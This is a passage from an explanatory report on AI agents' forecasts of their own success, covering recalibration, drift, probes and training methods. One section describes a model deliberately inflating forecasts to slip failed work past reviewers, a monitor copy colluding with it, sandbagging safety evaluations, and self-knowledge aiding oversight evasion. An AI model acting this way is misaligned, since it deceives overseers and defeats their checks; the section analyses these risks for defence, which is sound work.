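Errors that reviewers share matter most when the reviewers are confident, because a person who checks the work with the lowest forecasts first will never reach those cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. The only protection against failures that every reviewer accepts is to check some high-confidence work by another method, such as running new tests or asking a person.

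### When success rates drift

Recalibration relies on past results, so a change in the model, its tools or its tasks can make the correction wrong. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives this as one reason to avoid confidence estimators that need training on labelled runs.

Suppose the user has learned to correct B's forecasts by replacing 0.95 with 0.8 and 0.7 with 0.2. An update then lowers B's forecasts to 0.7 on the 50 tasks it mostly completes and 0.4 on the rest, while its results stay the same. The old correction turns the new 0.7 into 0.2, so a user who reviews everything below 0.6 now reviews all 100 tasks instead of 50. The update has improved B's own forecasts but made the corrected ones worse. A user who instead reviews the 50 tasks with the lowest forecasts still finds 40 failures.

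Such changes between versions do seem to happen. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs without seeing the source code and then estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated only weakly with the results. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, with estimates in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50%. But Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. A user who subtracted 20 points from Opus 5's estimates to correct for the error seen in Opus 4.8 would often leave them more than 30 points too low.

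These estimates are of the share of tests passed, not the chance of completing the whole task. The researchers also switched between versions from asking for the estimate as part of the task to asking in a separate message afterwards, so the models may not explain all of the change. This matters because a new prompt can invalidate a correction as easily as a new model can.

The person monitoring the work can also miss drift. Suppose B's success rate on its more confident group falls from 80% to 50%. A user who reviews only the less confident group sees the same results as before, while uncaught failures rise from 10 to 25 per 100 tasks. To notice the change, the user also has to review a random sample of the more confident group.

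Moving ten of the 50 reviews to the high-forecast group reduces the failures found from 40 to about 34, but it helps the user notice if that group's success rate drops. The user would expect to see two failures in those ten reviews while the success rate is 80%, and five after it falls to 50%. One batch might not be enough to show the drop, but a few would. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend recalibrating AI judges on trusted examples whenever the judges or the task change.

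### When a model misreports on purpose

So far, the forecasts have been honest even when wrong. But a model could deliberately give a particular piece of work a high forecast to get it past reviewers. Recalibration would not help, because it applies the same correction to every task with the same forecast.

A good record can't rule out a deliberate misreport on one important task, because these measures describe average behaviour. If B deliberately gave 0.95 instead of 0.7 to one task that it failed, its resolution would fall only from 0.090 to 0.084, far too little to notice in a sample of 100 tasks. The reliability term and AUROC would barely change either.

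Random reviews work better because the model can't influence which tasks the user picks. If the user checks ten of the 50 high-forecast tasks at random, a bad one has a 20% chance of review. If the model gave one bad task a high forecast in each of five such batches, the user would have about a 67% chance of reviewing at least one of them. The user should review every task where one failure could do serious harm, whatever its forecast.

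A model can't directly control a forecast made by a separate reviewer, but if the reviewer is a copy of the model, the two might cooperate. Khullar and colleagues note that earlier researchers raised this possibility for capable systems. They don't think the bias they found has the same cause, but its effect is similar because the monitor judges its own actions too favourably. Research on AI control, which designs safeguards that should work even against an uncooperative model, often uses a weaker but more trusted model as the monitor. Such a monitor may also share fewer mistakes with the model it checks. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of strong and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with more than 0.4 among the strong judges.

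Probes are another possibility because they don't rely on what the model states. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, a probe on three small coding models had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. The study did not include models that were trying to mislead anyone, so it doesn't show whether a probe would work on such a model.

Better self-knowledge could also make a model more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model might sandbag a safety evaluation, meaning it deliberately scores below its true ability. An overconfident model would find it hard to hit a chosen score. If it aimed for 40% by deliberately failing the other 60% of the tasks, but completed only half of those it attempted, it would score 20%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss by enough for evaluators to notice.

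Barkan and colleagues make a similar argument about misuse. An agent that knows in advance which actions will fail could do more harm when a failed action could lead to detection. The same ability would help an agent trying to avoid oversight. They conclude that poor self-knowledge limits several of these risks for now, but that self-knowledge could improve quickly and needs continued testing.

Improving a model's calibration and improving its resolution may not be equally risky. A model that knows only its average success rate could come close to a target score, because it could allow for failures without knowing which tasks it would fail. Choosing only actions that will work requires resolution. An overseer can sometimes get better forecasts without improving the model's own calibration or resolution, either by recalibrating the forecasts outside the model or by using a probe without showing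 the model its output. Training the model to state better forecasts, however, also improves the model's self-knowledge.

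## How training changes each failure

The simplest way to improve a model's forecasts is to correct the numbers without changing the model. More involved methods use a different checkpoint, fine-tune the model on better forecasts, or reward it for good forecasts during reinforcement learning. Any of these methods can lower the reliability term, but a method can raise resolution only if it adds information that the old forecast left out.

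### Recalibration after training

With two forecast values and a long record, a user can look up the success rate for each. When forecasts take many values, the user has to fit a curve to past results. Two common curves start from the forecast's logit, $z = \ln\frac{f}{1-f}$, which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a logit back into a probability, and the curves are

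$$\text{temperature scaling: } g(f) = \sigma(z/T), \qquad \text{Platt scaling: } g(f) = \sigma(az+b).$$

The user picks $T$, or $a$ and $b$, to get the best log score on past tasks. A temperature above 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that temperature scaling worked surprisingly well for most of the image and text classifiers they tested, although it has only one parameter. A stated confidence of 100% has an infinite logit, so the user has to cap it first.

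Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as the forecast rises. It finds the non-decreasing function $g$ that minimises $\sum_i (g(f_i) - y_i)^2$, where $f_i$ is the forecast for attempt $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The result is a step function. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the data determine where the steps begin and end, whereas ordinary binning fixes the edges in advance.

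The table shows what each method does to model B, assuming that the user knows the success rates exactly.

| Method | B's 0.95 becomes | B's 0.7 becomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.296 |
| Temperature scaling ($T = 3.5$) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.230 |
| Platt scaling ($a = 1.32$, $b = -2.51$) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.160 |

B completes only 20% of the tasks it rates 0.7. Temperature scaling does badly here because it can move a forecast towards 0.5 but never past it. Overconfident agents often rate nearly every task above 0.5 and fail most of them. Platt scaling can move these forecasts below 0.5 because its second parameter, $b$, shifts all the logits down together.

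None of the three methods raises resolution. Temperature and Platt scaling leave it unchanged because they give different forecasts different new values. Isotonic regression, which Dimitriadis and colleagues' method uses, can lower it by giving two different forecasts the same value, as happened with model D. If the software allows a negative $a$, Platt scaling with $a = -1$ and $b = 0$ would swap D's 0.8 and 0.2, making its forecasts as good as recalibrated B's.

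### Why a correction transfers poorly

Guo and colleagues assume that the correction is fitted and used on tasks from the same distribution. Xi and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by fitting isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA and applying it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions. On new TriviaQA questions, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.178 to 0.013. On the other three sets, average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.274, which is still large. The corrected forecasts' average Brier score on those sets was 0.236, worse than the score of about 0.17 from always forecasting each set's own success rate. AUROC stayed at about 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on the other sets, as expected, because isotonic regression can't change the order of forecasts except by creating ties.

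Part of the reason is that the model was right about 73% of the time on TriviaQA and 26% of the time on the other sets. The success rate at a given forecast depends on how hard the tasks are overall, even if the forecasts separate successes from failures as well as before. Model B gives its higher forecast to 80% of its successes and 20% of its failures. If those shares stay the same but B now completes only 20 tasks in 100, the higher forecast goes to 16 successes and 16 failures, and the lower one to 4 successes and 64 failures. A user who still applies the old correction takes the higher forecast to mean an 80% chance of success when the rate is now 50%, and the lower one to mean 20% when it is now 6%.

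If only the overall success rate has changed, the user can repair the correction without a new record for each forecast value. The odds of success for each forecast value change by the same factor as the overall odds. Here the overall odds fell from 1:1 to 1:4, so B's corrected odds of 4:1 are also divided by 4 and become 1:1. In Platt scaling, this lowers $b$ by $\ln 4$. But the AUROC of Qwen3-14B's confidence was also lower on the other sets, so more than the success rate had changed, and this repair would have been only approximate.

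### Choosing when to stop training

Models are trained to reduce a score called the loss, usually the log score. Developers usually save a model several times during training and keep the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits this loss into calibration error, the reliability term, and refinement error, the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. For the Brier score, refinement error is the uncertainty term minus resolution. The paper found that the two errors reach their minimums at different times during training, so the version with the lowest loss usually minimizes neither error.

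Suppose two saved versions of a model each succeed half the time. The earlier one has a reliability term of 0.01 and a resolution of 0.05, and the later one has 0.06 and 0.09. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, so a developer who compares those scores would keep the earlier version. After recalibration, though, the earlier version scores 0.20 and the later one 0.16.

Once a network has learned to separate its training examples almost perfectly, it can reduce its training loss further by making its predictions more extreme. This makes its predictions overconfident on new examples, while its ability to separate the outcomes may still be improving. Guo and colleagues saw a related pattern in an image classifier, whose error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its log score got worse.

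Berta and colleagues also prove that calibration error can change while refinement error stays the same, using a very simple model. Each case has a list of features, $x$, and the features for the two outcomes form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. The model forecasts $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. The direction of $w$ determines how well the forecasts separate the outcomes, and its length determines how extreme they are. Doubling all the weights doubles every logit, which changes the calibration error but not the refinement error. Berta and colleagues call the length the model's confidence level, and they call a measure of how well the direction separates the clouds its expertise level. The model is calibrated when the two levels are equal, which training does not guarantee. Temperature scaling corrects the length exactly if the two outcomes are equally common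 and the clouds lie symmetrically around zero. Otherwise it needs an added constant, like Platt scaling's $b$.

"Rethinking Early Stopping: Refine, Then Calibrate" recommends keeping the version of the model from training that has the lowest held-out loss after temperature scaling, then applying that scaling. In tests with two image networks on three image data sets, with ten training runs per combination, this version had a better log score on test images than the version with the lowest raw loss, even when both were temperature-scaled. The method also helped on most of the larger data sets in a collection of 196 tables, but the results on small or easy ones were less clear.

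These were ordinary classifiers, not models forecasting their own success. The result matters most for fine-tuning, which often repeats the same examples several times. Pretraining usually uses each text about once and tends to leave large language models fairly well calibrated. Developers could apply the advice unchanged to a probe or a separate forecasting model. If the same training also changes how often the model succeeds, the uncertainty term changes too, and refinement error can fall just because failures have become rare. Developers would then need to compare resolution as a share of the uncertainty term.

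### Teaching a model to state a probe's forecast

Recalibration can't recover information that the stated forecast leaves out, but a probe sometimes can. Xi and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-14B's activations for 10,000 TriviaQA questions, taken after the model finished reasoning and just before it wrote its answer. On EntityQuestions, one of the three unfamiliar sets, the model's stated confidence ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its ECE was 0.53. The probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and an ECE of 0.01.

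The Brier decomposition shows that the probe improved both reliability and resolution on other sets too. On TriviaQA, the reliability term fell from 0.052 with stated confidence to 0.001 with the probe, and resolution rose from 0.059 to 0.116. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, the reliability term fell from 0.207 to 0.009, and resolution rose from 0.023 to 0.077. On a set of mathematics problems, however, the probe's ranking was still informative but its probabilities were miscalibrated.

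The probe was also weak at ranking several answers to the same question. On questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65. When the model answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, the answer with the highest probe score was right for 77.8% of the questions, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9%. The probe therefore mostly shows which questions the model can answer, which is useful for deciding what to delegate but gives little help in choosing between finished attempts.

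A probe needs access to activations, which most users don't have. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the model to state the probe's forecast itself, in a process called self-distillation:

1. The model answered each training question 20 times, with its reasoning and a stated confidence.
2. The probe scored each response, and the researchers replaced the stated confidence with that score. In one response, the model named York instead of Glasgow as a European City of Culture with a confidence of 85, which became 66.
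3. A second language model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of the same model (the version before post-training) on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

The table compares the results on the three unfamiliar sets with those of lighter methods and other training targets.

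| Source of the forecast | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Fine-tuning without replacing the numbers | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| Fine-tuning on observed success rates | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Fine-tuning on probe scores | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

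Fine-tuning on probe scores cut ECE from 0.542 to 0.113 and improved the ranking. Fine-tuning with the original numbers hardly changed either measure, so the gains came from the probe scores. On SimpleQA-Verified, the hardest of the three sets, ECE fell about fivefold, but the forecasts' Brier score was still about 0.11, worse than the roughly 0.07 from always forecasting the success rate.

Probe scores were better training targets than success rates, even though the success rates were closer to the truth. To find out why, Xi and colleagues mixed the two. When they ranked questions by success rate and assigned them the probe's range of values, ECE on questions like those in the training set halved, from 0.096 to 0.047, but ECE on unfamiliar sets stayed at about 0.23. When they ranked questions by probe score and assigned them the success rates' values, ECE on unfamiliar sets fell to 0.145,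 so most of the benefit on new questions came from the ranking. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because it comes from the model's own activations, while success rates also contain differences that the activations don't reflect and that the model can only memorise one question at a time.

ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains the final confidence number directly with a version of the Brier score. It had the best AUROC and Brier score on unfamiliar sets, though Xi and colleagues ran it only once. But it trains only the final number, and some responses also state a confidence earlier, in their reasoning. In 28% of those responses, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

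No method eliminated all confident errors. In a separate experiment, Xi and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question four times, with the options in a different order each time. When the model chose the same wrong answer all four times, each source's average forecast was between 0.65 and 0.89, and the probe's was 0.67.

### What models learn from predicting their own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) gives a likely reason why such errors survive. The researchers trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They added a small set of trainable weights and a probe to each model, and minimised the squared difference between forecast and accuracy.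 They then tested the forecasts on topics left out of the training set.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this increase may come from the change in how confidence was measured, because the first figure uses stated numbers and the second uses the probe. The correlation also doesn't measure overconfidence, since adding the same amount to every forecast would leave it unchanged.

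Yax and colleagues then asked whether the forecasts followed accuracy or the consistency of the model's answers. They defined consistency as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always picks the same one. The two measures usually agree for a capable model, because the option it reliably picks is usually right. They differ most for reliably repeated errors. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 1% and its consistency is 0.88.

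On unfamiliar topics, the trained forecasts followed the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, their correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its forecasts were far too high on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. Training raised the overall correlation but did not teach the model to recognise errors that it makes every time.

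The same model did much better on arithmetic, where its forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the test questions were easy multiplications, similar to the harder multiplications and easy additions and subtractions in the training set. When models trained on arithmetic forecast their accuracy on science or medicine, their forecasts followed consistency again. Across all the sets, forecasts were closer to accuracy on questions that resembled the training questions and closer to consistency on the rest.

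Early in training, the models' forecasts came to track how consistent their answers were. On science and medicine, the forecasts later tracked accuracy almost perfectly for the training questions, but never did so for topics left out of training. A developer who used only training questions to decide when to stop would see steady progress even after the forecasts for new topics had stopped getting better at tracking accuracy.

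For delegation, this suggests collecting graded tasks like the ones the model will do, including ones it repeatedly fails. A model trained on other tasks may still give more informative forecasts, because consistency is a useful signal. But a coding agent that always misreads a certain kind of specification would probably stay confident when it does so. The evidence is indirect, since the models were small and answered without writing out their reasoning.

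### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning can change a model's answers as well as its forecasts. The usual method for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so this method doesn't reward calibration.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests why confidence often rises, which the missing incentive doesn't explain. The expected reward on a question is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses, so training keeps moving probability towards responses that earned the reward. The model becomes more confident in its outputs on the training questions, and this can carry over to new questions where it is wrong. Any mixture of correct responses would earn the same reward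 as a single correct response. The reward therefore allows the model to put all its probability on one correct response but doesn't require it, although the paper states that the best possible model would do this.

In one study, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 88% to above 98%. Overconfidence, measured as expected calibration error (ECE) counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more but left the model overconfident. Fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar tasks.

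GPT-4 became less calibrated during post-training, an early and well-known example that Kalai and colleagues also cite. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows only calibration plots, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence also got worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Later work found that other kinds of post-training do similar damage, and found ways to repair it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared four versions of a model and found that calibration was worst after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and best after further fine-tuning designed to improve it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pre-trained model to correct GPT-4o's confidence and reduced its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. These results suggest that much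 of the damage is a shift in the confidence scale, although a lower ECE doesn't rule out that the models also lost resolution.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the usual reward:

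$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81.

A model might seem able to exploit this reward by giving answers it knows are wrong with a confidence of 0, which makes the squared error zero. To see why that doesn't pay, take an answer with success chance $p$. The expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

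$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true chance of success $p$. It is then $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model has an incentive to give its best answer and to state its true chance of success. With only the Brier term, the expected reward at $q = p$ would be $-p(1-p)$, so a deliberately wrong answer would get the same expected reward as a certain success.

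Replacing the Brier score with the log score would also cause problems. If the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its probability of being correct $p$, its expected reward is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative unless $p$ is above about 65%. On any harder question, the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scores preserve the incentive for correctness if they are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

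Murphy's identity shows what this reward pays for. The average reward is the success rate minus the Brier score, which works out to

$$\bar{s}^2 + \text{resolution} - \text{reliability term}.$$

The reward weights resolution and calibration equally, but calibration is easier to learn. Model C, which always forecasts 0.9, has an average reward of 0.09. It could raise this to 0.25 by learning to always forecast 0.5. To gain another 0.09, it would have to learn to sort its tasks as well as Model B does.

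Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the training data would include questions the model couldn't answer reliably. They also trained models on mathematics, and tested each model on other datasets as well.

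| Test questions | Reward | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Five other sets | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
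| Five other sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Calibration improved greatly on the kind of question used in training, with little or no loss of accuracy. It also improved on other datasets but remained poor there, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 or 0.25. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to reason about uncertainty didn't produce the same improvement. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

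Ranking also improved, from no better than guessing to a moderate AUROC, but on HotpotQA most of the improvement in Brier score came from better calibration. The model trained only for correctness had a Brier score of 0.37, equal to its failure rate, which is what a model would score by stating 100% every time. Its reliability term was therefore about 0.14 and its resolution close to zero. RLCR lowered the Brier score to 0.21, with roughly 0.14 of the improvement coming from calibration and only 0.02 or 0.03 from higher resolution. A constant forecast of the RLCR model's 62% success rate would have scored 0.235.

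Simpler methods matched or beat RLCR at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in some tests. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of answers from the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, so recalibrating those probabilities might have worked about as well there. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained on graded answers had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR's advantage was clearest on unfamiliar questions. After training on HotpotQA, it had an AUROC of 0.68 on the other datasets, while token probabilities and the better of two such classifiers each had 0.60.

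Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. They prove that if a model is overconfident and its correct responses tend to carry higher confidence, a training step that raises accuracy will also tend to raise confidence, which makes calibration worse. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best final result, not the steps towards it. Ma and colleagues' own method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that neither reward affects the other part of the response. Its average accuracy over five mathematics sets matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning and was 4.3 points higher than RLCR's. It also reduced average ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

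### When a model never tries a low forecast

RLCR doesn't always improve ranking. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't rise. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on one test set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

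The cause Wang and colleagues propose is that reinforcement learning can only reward forecasts the model makes. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even among wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem, but states 95% in 99 responses out of 100 and 40% in the other one. If it writes eight responses per training step, there is a 92% chance that none of them states 40%, so training can't reward the lower number in that step, even though it would earn more. They prove that the push towards any confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. In this example, the push towards 40% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated the two numbers equally often. The model can still improve its average calibration by moving between the few high numbers it already uses.

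Damani and colleagues may have seen ranking improve more because they started from a base model, with no earlier post-training. Another of their results fits Wang and colleagues' account. When they fine-tuned the model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis before using RLCR on mathematics, its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78. But its accuracy on unfamiliar sets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the fine-tuning made it forget other skills.

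Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, also adds a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, correct responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. These targets still average 40%, but they also teach the model to distinguish correct responses from wrong ones. They then select equal numbers of responses for every target value, so that the model practises stating low confidence as often as high. The model learns to state its confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

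They tested this with five methods, including RLCR and Ma and colleagues' method, on 16 sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. With every method, starting from the fine-tuned model instead of the original gave lower calibration error and better ranking, with similar accuracy. Generating 50 responses per question would be a serious obstacle for coding agents. If each attempt takes 15 minutes, preparing the targets for one task would take 12.5 hours of running time.

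## How each failure changes with model size and capability

"Better models make better self-forecasts" can mean that larger models forecast their own success better than smaller ones in the same family, which developers train in similar ways. It can also mean that newer models forecast better than older ones, although these usually differ in size, training data and post-training. Or it can mean that models with a higher success rate on a set of tasks forecast better on those tasks. People often confuse these claims because newer models tend to be larger and more accurate. Of size, release date and success rate, only success rate enters the calculation of overconfidence, so a higher success rate can make a model look better calibrated even when its forecasts haven't changed.

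### What a higher success rate does by itself

A model's overconfidence shrinks when it succeeds more often but keeps giving the same forecasts. Model C, for example, forecasts 0.9 on every task and completes 50 out of 100, so its forecasts are 40 percentage points too high on average. If two successors also forecast 0.9 every time but complete 70 and 90, the gap falls to 20 points and then to zero.

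| | Model C | Successor completing 70 | Successor completing 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 40 points | 20 points | 0 |
| Reliability term | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reviews needed to find one failure, on average | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |

The last model is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are no better than C's at distinguishing the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Its user has fewer failures to find, but each one takes five times as many reviews to find because the forecasts don't help to locate it. A further successor that completed 97 tasks would be underconfident by seven points.

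A single model can show the same effect on tasks of different difficulty. In tests published in April 2026, Wu and colleagues measured GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) at 3.5% on medical exam questions, where it got 91% right, 70.5% on the factual questions of SimpleQA, where it got 21% right, and 73.8% on competition mathematics, where it got 12% right. Mean confidence can't exceed the success rate plus ECE, so GPT-4o's was at most about 95%, 92% and 86% on the three tasks. It was well calibrated on the medical questions mainly because it usually got them right.

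Wu and colleagues report that larger and more accurate models generally had more reliable confidence, with many exceptions. One of their measures, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the average error rate as a user accepts more and more answers, starting with the most confident. This average falls as accuracy rises, even if confidence ranks the answers no better than chance. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o scored 0.76, and a random order would have scored about 0.79. On the medical questions, it scored 0.05, compared with about 0.09 for a random order.

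### Size within one family

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models. It tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. Each model wrote a short analysis, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, so it gave its forecast after attempting the question. The study measured calibration with ECE and ranking with AUROC.

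The Qwen3 family is the best test of the effect of size, because its models had similar training and range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The table shows the post-trained versions with reasoning mode off. One AUROC column is for stated confidence, and the other is for the share of ten further answers that agreed with the original.

| Parameters | Success rate | ECE | Success rate + ECE | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement |
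|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 25% | 0.66 | 91% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 1.7 billion | 40% | 0.50 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 4 billion | 53% | 0.37 | 90% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion | 59% | 0.32 | 91% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 14 billion | 63% | 0.27 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 32 billion | 70% | 0.23 | 93% | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 235 billion | 73% | 0.19 | 92% | 0.73 | not tested |

From the smallest model to the largest, the success rate rose by 48 points and ECE fell by 47. Mean confidence stayed at about 90% to 93%, so calibration improved because the larger models succeeded more often, as it did for model C's successors.

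Stated confidence got better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones as models grew, but nearly all of the gain came by 4 billion parameters. Agreement between answers kept getting better at this up to 32 billion parameters. The agreement between the larger models' answers therefore contained information about their errors that was missing from their stated confidence. The smallest models' figures are less certain, because Tao and colleagues excluded up to 5,000 of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's responses for not following the instructions.

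### Post-training and reasoning

Tao and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models before and after post-training. Post-training improved stated confidence at every size, raising its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10 and lowering its ECE by 0.03 to 0.07. They write that post-training improved all three of their confidence measures, but in their full results the ECE of token probabilities got worse at all six sizes, by 0.02 to 0.10. The effect of post-training seems to depend on which kind of confidence is measured.

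Turning on reasoning mode lowered ECE at every size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.17 while the success rate rose from 53% to 77%. The rise in accuracy was large enough to explain all or nearly all of the fall in ECE at each size, although Tao and colleagues describe the improvement as one that doesn't need higher accuracy. Better ranking is stronger evidence that reasoning helps, with AUROC rising by 0.04 to 0.10 for every model except the smallest.

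These gains may come partly from excluding some responses. Tao and colleagues dropped responses that reached the length limit before giving an answer, a particular problem for reasoning models. If the dropped responses were mostly to hard questions, the remaining questions were easier. The paper gives the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy in reasoning mode as 67% in its discussion and 88% in its full results, a difference that dropped responses might explain.

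### Good calibration without good ranking

Tao and colleagues found little or no correlation between ECE and AUROC across the 80 models, especially when they measured confidence from hedging words such as "probably". To do so, they had a separate language model read each answer and estimate how certain it sounded. On average, this measure gave better calibration and ranking than stated numbers or token probabilities.

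However, part of hedging's success came from bad formatting. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge treated those responses as uncertain. Many were also wrong. This gave the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the 235-billion-parameter model, and helps explain why ranking had so little to do with calibration.

For stated confidence, the published results show a clearer relationship between ECE and AUROC. Models with an ECE below 0.2 mostly had AUROCs above 0.7, and models with an ECE above 0.5 mostly had AUROCs below 0.6. Very weak models tend to do badly on both measures. But a model with a low ECE can still rank its answers poorly. Phi-4-reasoning had an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.58. It was right on 92% of the questions that counted, and its mean confidence could have been as high as 99%. GPT-4o mini had a much worse ECE, 0.29,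 but its AUROC was 0.74, so its confidence would have been more useful for choosing which answers to check.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Barkan and colleagues examined whether models' forecasts before short coding tasks improved with capability within the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They ordered each family by its models' average scores on four capability tests, so the trends don't separate the effects of size and generation. As capability rose, the Claude models' overconfidence fell at every step and their AUROC tended to rise, although most of them still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure.

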